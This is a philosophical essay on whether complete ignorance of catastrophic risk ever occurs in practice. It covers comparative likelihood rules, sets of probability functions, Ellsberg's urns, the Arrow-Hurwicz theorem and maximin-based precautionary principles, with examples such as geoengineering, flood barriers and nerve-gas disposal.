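# Whether complete ignorance of catastrophic risk can be ruled out in practice

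## What is complete ignorance of a catastrophic risk, and who says it is rare?

Complete ignorance is an idea from the theory of choice under uncertainty. It describes a person who knows which outcomes are possible but cannot or will not say that any one is more likely than another, or that any two are equally likely. In *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter first published in 1957, Luce and Raiffa (2012) describe the basic problem, in which someone must choose among several acts, and how good each act is depends on which of several "states of nature" is the true one. For example, a farmer might choose between two crops whose yields depend on the weather. If she has rainfall records, she can assign a probability to a dry summer. If she has no records but has talked to her neighbours, she may still think a dry summer is more likely than a wet one. She is completely ignorant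 if she cannot or will not make even that kind of comparison.

A catastrophic risk is a non-zero chance of an outcome bad enough to count as a catastrophe for the people or society concerned. *Catastrophic Risk*, an overview by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, uses two disasters to show how this depends on who is affected. The Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people, was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for the state of Salzburg, but hardly for the world. The Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million, was a global catastrophe. Philosophers and economists disagree about exactly how bad an outcome must be to qualify, but that disagreement has little bearing on questions of likelihood. The definition requires only that the chance be above zero, so a risk can be catastrophic even if nobody knows how likely the outcome is.

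### From known probabilities to unawareness

Stefánsson sorts catastrophic risks by how much the decision-maker knows about their likelihood. The risks at one end have known probabilities. For example, astronomers can calculate with good confidence how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth, and for practical purposes a policy-maker can treat their answer as an objective probability that should guide her own expectations.

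For other risks, people have comparisons but no single number. His example is climate change. He takes from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman the claim that global warming has at least a 10 per cent chance of bringing catastrophic social and economic consequences. "At least 10 per cent" is a comparison because it means that a climate catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn that also holds nine red ones, but doesn't specify how much more likely.

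People are completely ignorant of a catastrophic risk when they know that the catastrophe could happen but can't say how its likelihood compares with that of any other outcome. Stefánsson suggests that human extinction through artificial intelligence is "arguably" such a case, since experts who put a figure on it would readily admit to guessing.

A person who has not even thought of the catastrophe is in the worst position. If she suspects that she has missed something important, her unawareness is conscious, and Stefánsson thinks it fair to say that there is no consensus on how she should then choose. If she suspects nothing, he sees no interesting question about how she should respond to the danger, though one can still ask whether her lack of suspicion was justified.

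Someone who knows the probabilities of outcomes can compare how likely they are, and someone who can compare them must be aware of them. Unawareness fits this scheme less well because it concerns particular outcomes. A person can compare the disasters she has thought of and still suspect that she has overlooked others.

Writers use the same words for different conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "ignorance" for not knowing the full set of possible outcomes, which Stefánsson calls unawareness, and "uncertainty" for any lack of precise probabilities, even when someone has partial information about them. Some computer scientists reserve "complete ignorance" for someone without even a list of possible states. Somebody who says that ignorance is common may therefore mean that unforeseen things often happen. That can be true even if people very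 rarely face a list of known possibilities with no idea how they compare.

### Lacking numbers and lacking comparisons

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable uncertainty, or "risk", from uncertainty that nobody can measure. In his 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg lists the situations in which Knight thought numerical probabilities inapplicable: when the decision-maker does not know the relevant statistical frequencies, when nobody can calculate the chances a priori, when the events are in some sense unique, or when an important decision must be made once and for all. Knightian uncertainty now usually means knowing the possible outcomes but being unable to give them numerical probabilities.

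The list and the definition both concern numbers, and neither excludes comparisons. Knightian uncertainty therefore covers two of Stefánsson's levels, the one with only comparisons and the one with bare awareness. Complete ignorance is its most extreme form.

There are degrees of uncertainty between Knightian uncertainty and risk. Under bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability falls within some range, such as 10 to 20 per cent, and have no view about where in the range it falls. If the range is very narrow, such as 1.99 to 2 per cent, they are practically in a situation of risk, while if it runs from 1 to 99 per cent, they are close to having no idea. Pure Knightian uncertainty is the limiting case in which they cannot state a range at all. Stating a range amounts to comparing the probability with two known odds, such as the odds of drawing a certain ball from an urn, so anyone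 who can give an informative range is not completely ignorant.

Someone can lack numerical probabilities without being completely ignorant, as an example in Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) illustrates. A decision-maker is considering solar geoengineering to reduce global warming. She has evidence, or a general theory, that it would make a climate catastrophe somewhat less likely, but she cannot say by how much. She also thinks that such a novel intervention may make some unforeseen harm more likely, again by an amount she cannot state. She may still judge that the reduction in the first danger more than offsets the increase in the second. She has then made three comparisons without any numbers, while knowing that there are possible outcomes she is unaware of, and the third comparison bears directly on what she should do.

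Comparing likelihoods can limit what the probabilities could be, but some comparisons limit them very little. Suppose someone ranks four mutually exclusive outcomes by likelihood. If any probabilities fit her ranking, they add up to no more than one, so the lowest-ranked outcome cannot have a probability above one quarter. But suppose instead that she compares the same catastrophe under two policies and judges it less likely under the first. The probabilities could then be 80 and 90 per cent, or one in a million and two in a million. We can infer from her judgement which policy is safer with respect to that catastrophe, but almost nothing about how likely the catastrophe is. She could therefore be in pure Knightian uncertainty about its probability and still be far from completely ignorant.

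A person may also be able to compare the likelihood of some possibilities but not others. Ellsberg asks his readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, while the probability of drawing yellow could be anything from zero to two thirds. A person who knows only this can tell that "black or yellow" is more likely than red, but not whether yellow is more likely than red. Ellsberg describes her state of information as neither ignorance nor risk, and a great deal of real uncertainty is surely like this.

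A referee objected to Stefánsson that likelihood judgements made under scientific uncertainty deserve little weight because so little knowledge supports them. Stefánsson adopts the risk analyst Terje Aven's account of scientific uncertainty, which is roughly that scientists either have no accurate model for predicting an action's effects or have one but are very unsure what figures to put into it. He grants that judgements made under such uncertainty should count for less than probabilities drawn from long-run frequencies, but he argues that they should still count for something, because incomplete models, some data and expert opinion are still information. That seems right, so a regulator who says the science is unsettled is not necessarily saying that she is completely ignorant.

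### What the completely ignorant would prefer

Someone who is completely ignorant has not compared how likely the possibilities are. This is easily confused with thinking them all equally likely, but a person who thinks heads and tails equally likely has compared them and judged neither more likely.

Theorists have tried to capture the difference in terms of preference. In their 1972 essay *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, the economists Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) offer what they call a possible characterisation of complete ignorance. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, a book on the questions in his article, contains a test that requires no knowledge of the field. An urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the others is either yellow or black, so there are zero, one or two yellow balls. You can bet that there are no yellow balls or that there is at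 least one, and the prize is the same for either bet. Which bet would you prefer?

Complete ignorance here means that your preferences don't depend on how events are labelled and don't change when two events that always bring the same payoffs are merged into one. Merging "one yellow" and "two yellow", which pay the same under either bet, leaves a choice between a prize on one event and a prize on the only other event. Swapping the labels turns each bet into the other, so you must be indifferent between them. By the same reasoning, you must be indifferent between betting on "one yellow" and betting against it, and likewise for "two yellow". Someone who thought the three numbers equally likely would instead bet against each of them, because that would give her two chances in three of winning rather than one.

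Defined this way, complete ignorance is a strange state, and Ellsberg calls it "elusive". He also notes that the merging condition fails for anyone who acts as if every possibility on the list had at least some small positive probability, which he thinks is generally realistic. This is a fair reason to expect few people to be completely ignorant in this sense, but a weaker reason to think they can compare the possibilities, because a person may give each of three disasters some minimum credence and have no view about which is likeliest.

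### Who says that it is rare

In a 2019 paper on the precautionary principle in *Risk Analysis*, Stefánsson defines complete ignorance as a situation "where one is not able or willing to make any comparative likelihood judgments". The paper's proofs raise problems for certain versions of the principle, but they concern people who can compare at least some likelihoods. He says they have no implications for a version that applies only under complete ignorance. Footnote 9, attached to the definition, contains the plainest statement of the view that such ignorance is rare. In it he subscribes to the view that "we are almost never in situations of complete ignorance", and adds that he will not argue for it there.

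Because of the word "any", a single comparison is enough to take a person out of complete ignorance, which makes his claim easier to defend than it first sounds. The phrase "able or willing" makes it harder to defend, since a sceptic who could compare two dangers but refuses to because her evidence is too thin counts as completely ignorant. The footnote is therefore partly about what people are prepared to judge. "Almost" allows for exceptions, and extinction through artificial intelligence, his own later example of bare awareness, may be one.

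Writing on regulation contains a related claim about a broader category, pure Knightian uncertainty. On this view, the typical regulatory problem is at worst one of manageably bounded uncertainty. Regulators can often take probabilities from observed frequencies. Where they have no frequencies, they can use Bayesian methods or assign probabilities to the various probabilities that might be correct. Failing that, they can often state a range, perhaps between 2 and 30 per cent for a catastrophic outcome from a pandemic or from climate change. The claim covers only the problems that regulators usually meet, at least over significant stretches of time, and it leaves room for exotic cases, for example in the early stages of a pandemic or with a new technology.

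If that claim is true, then complete ignorance is rare in regulation too, because everyone who is completely ignorant is also in pure Knightian uncertainty. The converse does not follow. Even if Stefánsson is right that people can nearly always compare something, regulators could still often be unable to put any useful range on the dangers they face. His claim in the footnote is therefore weaker than the regulatory claim, but it covers people in general, not just regulators.

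Statisticians had said similar things long before. I. J. Good, whom Ellsberg quotes at length, wrote in 1952 that in most practical applications people regard the probability of a hypothesis as lying between bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.8. He reasoned that anyone ready to accept the hypothesis on a small amount of evidence must already put its probability above 0.1. This argument suits a statistician's everyday hypotheses but applies poorly to catastrophes, since nobody would accept many of these hypotheses on slight evidence, and their probabilities may be far below 0.1. Leonid Hurwicz made the more modest observation in 1951 that statisticians often know too little to settle on one probability distribution but enough to exclude some.

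Luce and Raiffa discussed Hurwicz's proposal for such cases, and in a passage that Ellsberg reproduces, they ask whether some of the distributions a person finds reasonable might be more reasonable than others. They want a theory that allows for partial information, and they object to decision rules that treat people as more ignorant than they are. Their question doesn't include an estimate of how often people have such information.

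Ellsberg comes closest to conceding outright that complete ignorance is rare, but he then turns to a lesser form: "If 'complete ignorance' is rare or nonexistent, 'considerable' ignorance is surely not." By considerable ignorance he means that a person may judge one event likelier than another, or even much likelier, and still think on reflection that she knows very little and cannot rely on that judgement. He expects this wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and gives the results of research and development and the performance of a new president as examples. His remark is a reason to doubt that much follows from Stefánsson's footnote, because a person who makes a comparison she does not trust is no longer completely ignorant but may still know too little to act on it.

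The definition of complete ignorance matters because decision theorists usually prescribe certain rules specifically for it, including maximin (choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad). How rare complete ignorance is therefore determines how often it can justify using these rules when a catastrophe threatens.

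## What exactly is being claimed, and what would establish it?

To find out how rare complete ignorance is, we need to know which comparisons of likelihood are enough to rule it out. Some aren't enough, because anyone who understands "more likely" can make them. To identify these, we can write down the rules that likelihood comparisons should obey and see which comparisons follow from the rules alone.

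### Rules for comparing likelihoods

Let A, B and C be things that might happen, and write A ≿ B for "A is at least as likely as B". The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed the standard rules, which Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, gives in roughly this form:

- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Additivity: if C cannot happen together with A or with B, then A ≿ B exactly when (A or C) ≿ (B or C). Adding the same separate possibility to both sides changes nothing.
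- Nothing is less likely than the impossible: A ≿ ∅ for every A, where ∅ is a contradiction. A logical certainty is strictly more likely than ∅.
- Completeness: for every A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.

In the appendix to his paper on the precautionary principle, Stefánsson adopts all of these except completeness. A decision-maker in his framework can therefore rank a flood against a dam failure without ranking either against a pandemic. Some theorists argue that rationality also requires completeness.

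Suppose that A entails B. For example, a flood that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand. B then consists of A plus the other ways B could come true, which here are floods that kill at least a thousand people but fewer than a million. Those other ways are at least as likely as the impossible, so adding A to both sides gives B ≿ A by additivity. A possibility is therefore always at least as likely as anything that entails it, even without assuming completeness.

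A person can make comparisons of this kind while knowing nothing about floods. If Stefánsson's definition of complete ignorance as making no comparisons at all were taken literally, no one who can follow an entailment would count as completely ignorant. Complete ignorance must therefore mean making no comparisons beyond those that follow from logic. People sometimes get these logical comparisons wrong. Stefánsson mentions the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. But that is a mistake in reasoning, and it doesn't show that they are ignorant about the world.

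The same rules let a person derive new comparisons from those she already has. Konek imagines a game-show contestant who must guess which of three doors hides a car. She thinks door a is more likely than door b, and door b more likely than door c. Once we cancel whatever two possibilities have in common, logic leaves only six comparisons open, and her ranking settles five of them. For instance, "a or c" must be more likely than b, because a alone is. Her ranking doesn't settle whether a is more likely than "b or c". Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent fit her ranking and make a more likely, but 40, 35 and 25 per cent also fit and make a less likely. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard observe that in larger problems, a person's initial comparisons may leave a great many pairs undecided.

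### Sets of probability functions

A probability function gives every possibility a number between 0 and 1. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the number for "A or B" is the sum of their numbers. Theorists often use a set of these functions to represent someone who can compare the likelihood of some possibilities but not others. For that person, A is at least as likely as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. If some functions give A the higher number and others give B the higher number, the person has no comparison between the two.

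*Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard, 2021) uses the set of *all* probability functions to represent a patient who has just learned that a certain gland and a certain disease exist. This set captures complete ignorance exactly. If B does not entail A, then B could be true while A is false, and some function gives that situation a probability of 1. That function ranks B above A, so the functions do not all agree that A ≿ B. The only comparisons left are the free ones, where B entails A.

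One piece of testimony and one examination are enough to end the patient's ignorance. Her doctor tells her that if the gland is swollen, she is more likely than not to have the disease, so we discard every function that conflicts with this. An examination then shows that the gland is swollen, and we update the remaining functions on that fact. All of them now give the disease a probability above one half, although the exact probability differs between them.

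Two more examples show that being able to compare dangers is different from being able to put bounds on them. Suppose a government is building two identical reactors of an untried design. Nobody can say anything about the probability of a meltdown except that it is the same for both. The wind blows towards the capital half the time, whatever happens at the reactors. Let A be a meltdown at the northern reactor, and let B be a meltdown at the southern one while the wind is blowing towards the capital. The set then contains a function for every number p from 0 to 1, with

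P(A) = p and P(B) = p/2.

A ≿ B holds under all of these functions. Logic alone doesn't establish the comparison, because B could happen without A. It rests on weather records and on the reactors being identical. Yet the official who makes it has no bounds on A's probability, and knows only that B's can't exceed one half.

Ding and colleagues distinguish two senses in which A could also be *more* likely than B. The stronger sense requires every function to give A the higher probability, while the weaker requires only that every function give A at least as high a probability as B and that at least one give it a higher one. Here A is more likely only in the weaker sense, because the function with p = 0 gives both events a probability of zero. If the official could rule out that a meltdown is impossible, A would be more likely in both senses.

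Now suppose that she has to choose between two flood barriers. The probability that the first will fail within a century (A) is between 10 and 20 per cent, and for the second (B) it is between 15 and 25 per cent. Any value in one range can go with any value in the other. One probability function gives A 20 per cent and B 15, and another gives A 10 and B 25. These functions rank the barriers differently, so she can't say which is safer. She can still say that each barrier is more likely to hold than to fail, so she is not completely ignorant, but that doesn't help her choose.

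Even if regulators can nearly always state an informative range for each policy's risk, they may still be unable to tell which policy is more dangerous, because the ranges can overlap.

There is a technical catch. As Stefánsson points out, his rules don't guarantee that a person's comparisons fit any set of probability functions. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that even adding completeness doesn't guarantee a fit with a single function. Konek reproduces their example, which has five mutually exclusive possibilities, a to e. Suppose someone judges that

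- d is more likely than "a or c",
- "b or c" is more likely than "a or d", and
- "a or e" is more likely than "c or d".

If we write these as inequalities between probabilities, add them and cancel, we find that "b or e" must be more probable than "a, c or d". But de Finetti's rules allow her to rank those two the other way round.

The remedy is a stronger form of additivity. Alon and Lehrer (2012) explain it in *Subjective multi-prior probability* by analogy with bookkeeping. Each line of a ledger has one event in the credit column and one in the debit column, and every state of the world appears equally often in the two columns. If the credit event is at least as likely as the debit event in every line but the last, then in the last line the debit event must be at least as likely as the credit event. Their version also allows the last line to be repeated any number of times. For a finite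 number of states, they prove that this rule and a few elementary ones hold exactly when some set of probability functions fits the person's comparisons.

Calculations with sets therefore require somewhat more coherence than Stefánsson assumes. This matters little for whether someone is ignorant, because a person whose comparisons are incoherent has still made comparisons.

### Ties and gaps

A and B are tied if A ≿ B and B ≿ A, and there is a gap between them if neither holds. Konek gives an example of a gap. He is neither more nor less confident that copper will cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than that nickel will cost over £3, and he is not equally confident of both. He has no opinion on how they compare. At least under the formal rules, symmetry alone doesn't turn a gap into a tie. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), for example,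 contains a likelihood ordering in which two hemispheres are incomparable.

It can be difficult to tell ties and gaps apart in practice, since a person may decline to pick a side in either case. The usual test is to make one side slightly more likely. If you think heads and tails are equally likely, you must think that "heads, or the one yellow ball is drawn from an urn of a thousand balls" is more likely than tails, because it is slightly more likely than heads. A small improvement always breaks a tie. But if we add the yellow ball to the claim about the copper price, Konek will presumably still have no opinion about whether the result is more likely than the claim about the nickel price, so the two claims were not tied.

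The same thing happens with the flood barriers. If we raise the range for A by one percentage point, to 11–21 per cent, it still overlaps with the range for B and the functions still disagree. Raising it by 15 points, to 25–35 per cent, makes A at least as likely as B.

The test can rule out a tie more easily than it can establish a gap. A person may fail to notice a difference of one in a thousand. She may also think B is more likely without realizing it, in which case a slight improvement to A wouldn't change the order. Philosophers who apply the same test to values, such as whether one career is better than another, have also objected that the comparison may be vague. On their view, it may be indeterminate which is better, which is different from it being false that either is better and false that they are equally good. A careful tester would therefore improve each side in turn, and by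 more than one amount.

### Three claims about what people can compare

The *minimal claim* is that real decision-makers can almost always make at least one likelihood comparison that does not follow from logic alone. Stefánsson's footnote amounts to this claim once we set aside the comparisons that do follow from logic alone. The *decision-relevant claim* is that they can almost always compare the likelihoods that the choice depends on. The *completeness claim* is that they can compare the likelihoods of every pair of possibilities.

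Ding and colleagues' patient shows that the weaker of these claims can hold without the stronger ones. Suppose she wants to take a drug with unpleasant side effects only if she is more likely than not to have the disease. After the doctor's remark but before the examination, she can say that having a swollen gland and the disease is more likely than having a swollen gland without it. This comparison doesn't follow from logic alone, but she can't use it to decide whether to take the drug, because she has no idea whether her gland is swollen. After the examination she can make the comparison she needs, but she still can't compare everything. The probability of disease could be anywhere between one half and one, so she can't say whether she is more likely to have it than to get at least one head in two tosses of a coin.

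Someone can make many comparisons and still lack the one a decision requires. The game-show contestant can make five of the six comparisons that logic alone doesn't settle. But to decide whether to take an even-money bet that the car is behind door a, she needs the sixth, which is whether the car is more likely to be there than not.

The implications mostly hold in the other direction. Someone who can compare every pair can compare those that matter to her choice, and if she can compare those, she can make at least one comparison, though it may be a free one. Some decisions don't depend on likelihoods, for instance when one option turns out at least as well as the other whatever happens. These decisions should not count as evidence for the decision-relevant claim.

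The minimal claim also needs to be restricted to comparisons in which at least one side involves the catastrophe. The other side can be a coin toss or a draw from an urn, as in the climate example. Without this restriction, the claim is trivially true, because nearly everyone can say that a die is less likely to land on six than not, and this has nothing to do with whether they are ignorant of a pandemic.

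The strength of the decision-relevant claim depends on the rule for choosing. Stefánsson discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's version of the precautionary principle, which favours the act that is less likely to be fatal, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough. To apply it, a regulator has to compare the fatal outcomes with each other and with some standard of what is negligible, and also judge whether the difference between their likelihoods meets some standard. Stefánsson concedes that it may be questionable to assume that people can order such differences under scientific uncertainty. A regulator could therefore easily satisfy the minimal claim and still be unable to use this rule.

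### Choosing, judging and having evidence

Saying that someone "can" make a comparison is also ambiguous. For de Finetti and Leonard Savage, another founder of the subjective theory of probability, being more confident of A than of B is roughly a matter of preferring a dollar bet on A to a dollar bet on B. Others, including Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce, think that a comparison is a judgement, which may explain a preference but is distinct from it. Konek illustrates their view with two people in a state of nirvana, who are indifferent between every prospect and the status quo. They have the same preferences but may still disagree about what is likely. One can also ask whether a comparison is justified, meaning that the available evidence supports it, even if no one has made it.

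People often choose without having judged which outcome is more likely. John Maynard Keynes described someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He thought that rain might then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that the decision to take an umbrella would be arbitrary. The walker will still either take one or leave it, and an observer who treated every choice as evidence of such a judgement would credit her with an opinion she doesn't have.

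Choices that follow a consistent rule can mislead too. Alon and Lehrer describe how someone with gaps in her judgements could still rank all events by their lowest probabilities. Suppose A's probability now lies between 10 and 30 per cent and B's between 15 and 25. She would rather bet on B than on A, because B's lowest probability is 15 per cent and A's is 10. But she would also rather bet *against* B than against A, because the lowest probability of "not B" is 75 per cent and that of "not A" is 70. If each bet revealed a comparison, she would think B more likely than A and "not B" more likely than "not A", which the rules forbid. A better test of choice, along lines that Ding and colleagues mention, is whether she would pay something to have her prize depend on one event and not the other, since someone who is choosing arbitrarily has no reason to pay. The test should also cover bets against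 the events.

People can also make judgements that their evidence doesn't justify. Stefánsson doubts that it would be prudent to base decisions on experts' guesses about extinction through artificial intelligence, or even on the comparisons in those guesses. But experts who guess are evidently able and willing to compare, so this case is an exception to his "almost never" only if comparisons have to be justified. By contrast, he says that epistemologists would typically consider it justified to judge that solar geoengineering would make a climate catastrophe less likely.

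The evidence can also support comparisons that nobody has made. If Konek's contestant has good grounds for ranking the doors as she does, she has equally good grounds for thinking "a or c" more likely than "b or c", though Konek describes her as having no view on this.

### The standard of proof

For a single decision, the table lists what would establish or refute each claim about the decision-maker.

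| | Shown in choice | Held as a judgement | Justified by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal claim | Holds if she would pay to swap one bet involving the catastrophe for another, and her bets against the same events agree. Fails if she would pay for no such swap, even after small improvements. | Holds if she sincerely makes one comparison involving the catastrophe. Fails if she has no opinion on any such pair. | Holds if her evidence supports one such comparison. Fails if it leaves all of them open. |
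| Decision-relevant claim | Holds if her bets rank the likelihoods on which the choice depends. Fails if small improvements to either side leave her unwilling to pay for a swap. | Holds if she has an opinion about those likelihoods in particular. Fails if her opinions are all about other pairs. | Holds if data, theory or testimony support an order or a tie between them. Fails if the evidence is compatible with either order. |
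| Completeness claim | Holds if her bets rank every pair and obey the rules. Fails if there is one pair that they do not rank. | Holds if she has an opinion on every pair. Fails if there is one gap. | Holds if her evidence settles every pair. Fails if there is one pair that it leaves open. |

The minimal claim is easy to confirm in a particular case and hard to refute. One comparison confirms it, while a sceptic would have to show that the person has none, and she may not have thought of every comparison she could make. The completeness claim is hard to confirm, and one missing comparison refutes it. A problem with ten mutually exclusive outcomes has 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. After we remove the free comparisons and cancel whatever two combinations share, 28,501 comparisons remain to be settled. Nobody has considered all of these, so a defender would have to argue that people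 are disposed to form the missing opinions, or that rationality commits them to doing so.

None of this settles a claim that something is *almost never* the case. Such a claim is about frequency, so one counterexample doesn't refute it and a few favourable cases don't prove it. It also needs to state which class of decisions it covers. Suppose a government makes 10,000 decisions about risk in a year, 50 of them about unprecedented technologies, and its officials are completely ignorant in 40 of those 50 and in no others. Complete ignorance would then almost never occur in decisions about risk as a whole (0.4 per cent), but would usually occur in decisions about unprecedented technologies (80 per cent).

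The class of decisions the claim covers has to be fixed before anyone looks at the cases. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every awkward case as exotic, and no evidence could count against the claim. Counting all human decisions would make the claim too easy to defend, since most have nothing to do with catastrophe. A more useful class is real decisions in which somebody has recognised a catastrophe as a possible outcome of at least one option. This class includes both familiar and new dangers but leaves out catastrophes that nobody has thought of, which raise the separate problem of unawareness. Results for new technologies should still be reported separately, since complete ignorance could be rare overall but common there.

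## Why does it matter whether likelihoods can be compared?

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, is the best-known way to choose without any view about what is likely. Suppose a farmer could lose everything with one crop but only half her income with another. Under maximin she plants the second, however well the first might do in a good year. She has to rank the outcomes but not compare their likelihoods, and her views about the weather don't affect her choice. That is hard to defend if she knows something about the weather, so defenders of maximin usually reserve it for people who know very little about likelihoods.

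### Choosing under complete ignorance

Arrow and Hurwicz worked out which decision rules are open to someone who is completely ignorant. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates their theorem. Two of its conditions, those from Ellsberg's three-ball urn, are that relabelling the states makes no difference, and that merging states makes no difference if each option has the same outcome in all of them. The theorem also requires that her ranking of two options not depend on what else is available, and that an option be at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Together, these conditions imply that only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter.

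The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof. Suppose there are three states, and for each option we list its payoff in each state on a scale from 0 to 100.

- Compare (0, 0, 100) with (100, 100, 0). Neither distinguishes between the first two states, so we can merge them. That leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0), which differ only in their labels, so the two options are equally good.
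- Relabelling turns (100, 100, 0) into (0, 100, 100). So (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 100) are equally good too.
- The option (0, 60, 100) is at least as good as (0, 0, 100) and no better than (0, 100, 100). Since those two are equally good, it must be exactly as good as both.

The middle outcome therefore makes no difference. By the same reasoning, if we list a thousand states, a policy that leads to catastrophe in one of them is no better than a policy that leads to it in 999, provided their best and worst outcomes are the same.

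This is hard to accept, because (0, 100, 100) is never worse than (0, 0, 100) and is better in one state, which most people would consider a reason to prefer it. But if we also require such an option to be strictly preferred, the conditions contradict one another. Anyone who insists on that requirement can't both be completely ignorant in Arrow and Hurwicz's sense and rank her options consistently.

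Complete ignorance doesn't lead straight to maximin either. Hurwicz himself proposed giving some fixed weight to the best outcome and the rest to the worst. Maximin is the special case in which the best outcome gets no weight. To single out maximin, the mathematician John Milnor added, among other conditions, one about hedging. Under this condition, if two options are equally good, an option that yields the average of their outcomes in every state is no worse. For example, (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) are equally good, so (0, 50, 50) must be at least as good as either. Its worst outcome is the same but its best is only half as good, so halving the best outcome hasn't made the option worse. We can keep halving it until almost nothing is left. If tiny changes in outcomes can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, the best outcome has no weight. An optimist would reject the hedging condition and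 keep giving the best outcome some weight.

Maskin also gives conditions for a refinement called lexicographic maximin, which compares options with equally bad worst outcomes by their next-worst outcomes, and so on. This rule does rank (0, 100, 100) above (0, 0, 100). But its rankings depend on how finely we divide the states. (0, 100) and (100, 0) are tied, but if we split the first state in two, they become (0, 0, 100) and (100, 100, 0), and the second wins. Anyone using the rule therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing the states, which someone who is completely ignorant doesn't have.

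In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) relax a different assumption. They allow a person to be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. The proof above chains indifferences together, so it doesn't work in their theory. The extreme outcomes still take priority, but the events that produce the outcomes can now have a secondary effect. Jaffray and Cohen find that such behaviour is still incompatible with assigning personal probabilities to events.

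### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to defend his principles of justice, which he imagined people choosing without knowing their own place in society. He thought the rule plausible when three conditions hold:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely uncertain about them.
- She cares little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
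- The options that maximin rules out have outcomes she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the conditions worked best in combination, and he regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

In *A core precautionary principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) turned Rawls's conditions into a rule for environmental policy. He imagines a choice between two offers. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Being shot is the worst outcome, so under maximin you should take the second offer. That seems sensible if you have no idea how likely the outcomes are and don't much care about the extra $50. Gardiner concludes that when these conditions hold and the threat is credible, we should take precautions against the worst case.

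He thinks climate change is a good example. The climate system is so complex that the size, distribution and timing of the damage are uncertain. The damage may be catastrophic, while stabilising emissions is expensive but manageable for the world economy. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle fits our intuitions about such cases, and argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation fits them better.

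Neither Rawls nor Gardiner requires complete ignorance. Their condition concerns probabilities, and Gardiner allows for people who have some information about probabilities but good reason to discount it heavily. Someone could judge that being shot under the first offer is less likely than being slapped under the second and still take the second, because the chance of being shot might be 80 per cent and the chance of being slapped 90 per cent. She might change her mind if she could make a more informative comparison, such as that being shot is less likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of ten million. So even if complete ignorance never occurs, Gardiner's principle could still apply to people who can make only uninformative comparisons.

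A common complaint is that the principle is trivial, because we don't need a special principle to know that we should remove a danger of catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. But real precautions are often expensive. Deep cuts in emissions could raise energy prices and increase poverty, and it isn't plausible that governments should care little about these effects.

A defender can reply by relaxing the requirement that the chooser care little about gains. The chooser would then ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much she would give up to avoid it. Suppose a new technology, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban, but a government that could easily absorb the loss has good reason to allow the technology, even without any probabilities. The ban would look much better if the worst case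 were mass death and the best case a modest profit.

This makes the principle less trivial, but people must then judge how much better or worse the outcomes are, and the principle gives little guidance when both the possible loss and the possible gain are enormous. Applying maximin to one danger after another can also be ruinous. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

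The economist Richard Musgrave and other critics of Rawls objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible. The other offers a 60 per cent chance of something very bad and a 40 per cent chance of something just short of terrible. Under maximin we must choose the second, which seems absurd.

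But the example relies on probabilities that the chooser isn't supposed to have. Without them, she can't know that she is giving up near-certain wealth to avoid a tiny risk, and choosing maximin doesn't show that she is infinitely averse to risk. This reply works only if she really is that ignorant. If she knows that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, her position is much like the one in the example, and the objection applies again.

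One defence of paying attention to worst cases doesn't depend on ignorance. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known exactly. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and shows how it can support giving worst cases more weight without making them the only consideration. If she is right, precaution could be justified even if complete ignorance never occurs, though not necessarily in the form of maximin.

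### Two policies that risk the same catastrophe

In Gardiner's example, only one of the offers could get you shot, but in many real choices every option could end in the same disaster. Suppose a government has to destroy a stock of old nerve-gas shells. It can build an incinerator at the depot, or build an identical one at the other end of the country and send the shells there by rail. The two plans cost the same. Under either plan, the best outcome is safe disposal and the worst is a release that kills 10,000 people.

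Maximin ranks the plans equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Their best outcomes are also the same, so by Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem, a completely ignorant official must be indifferent between them.

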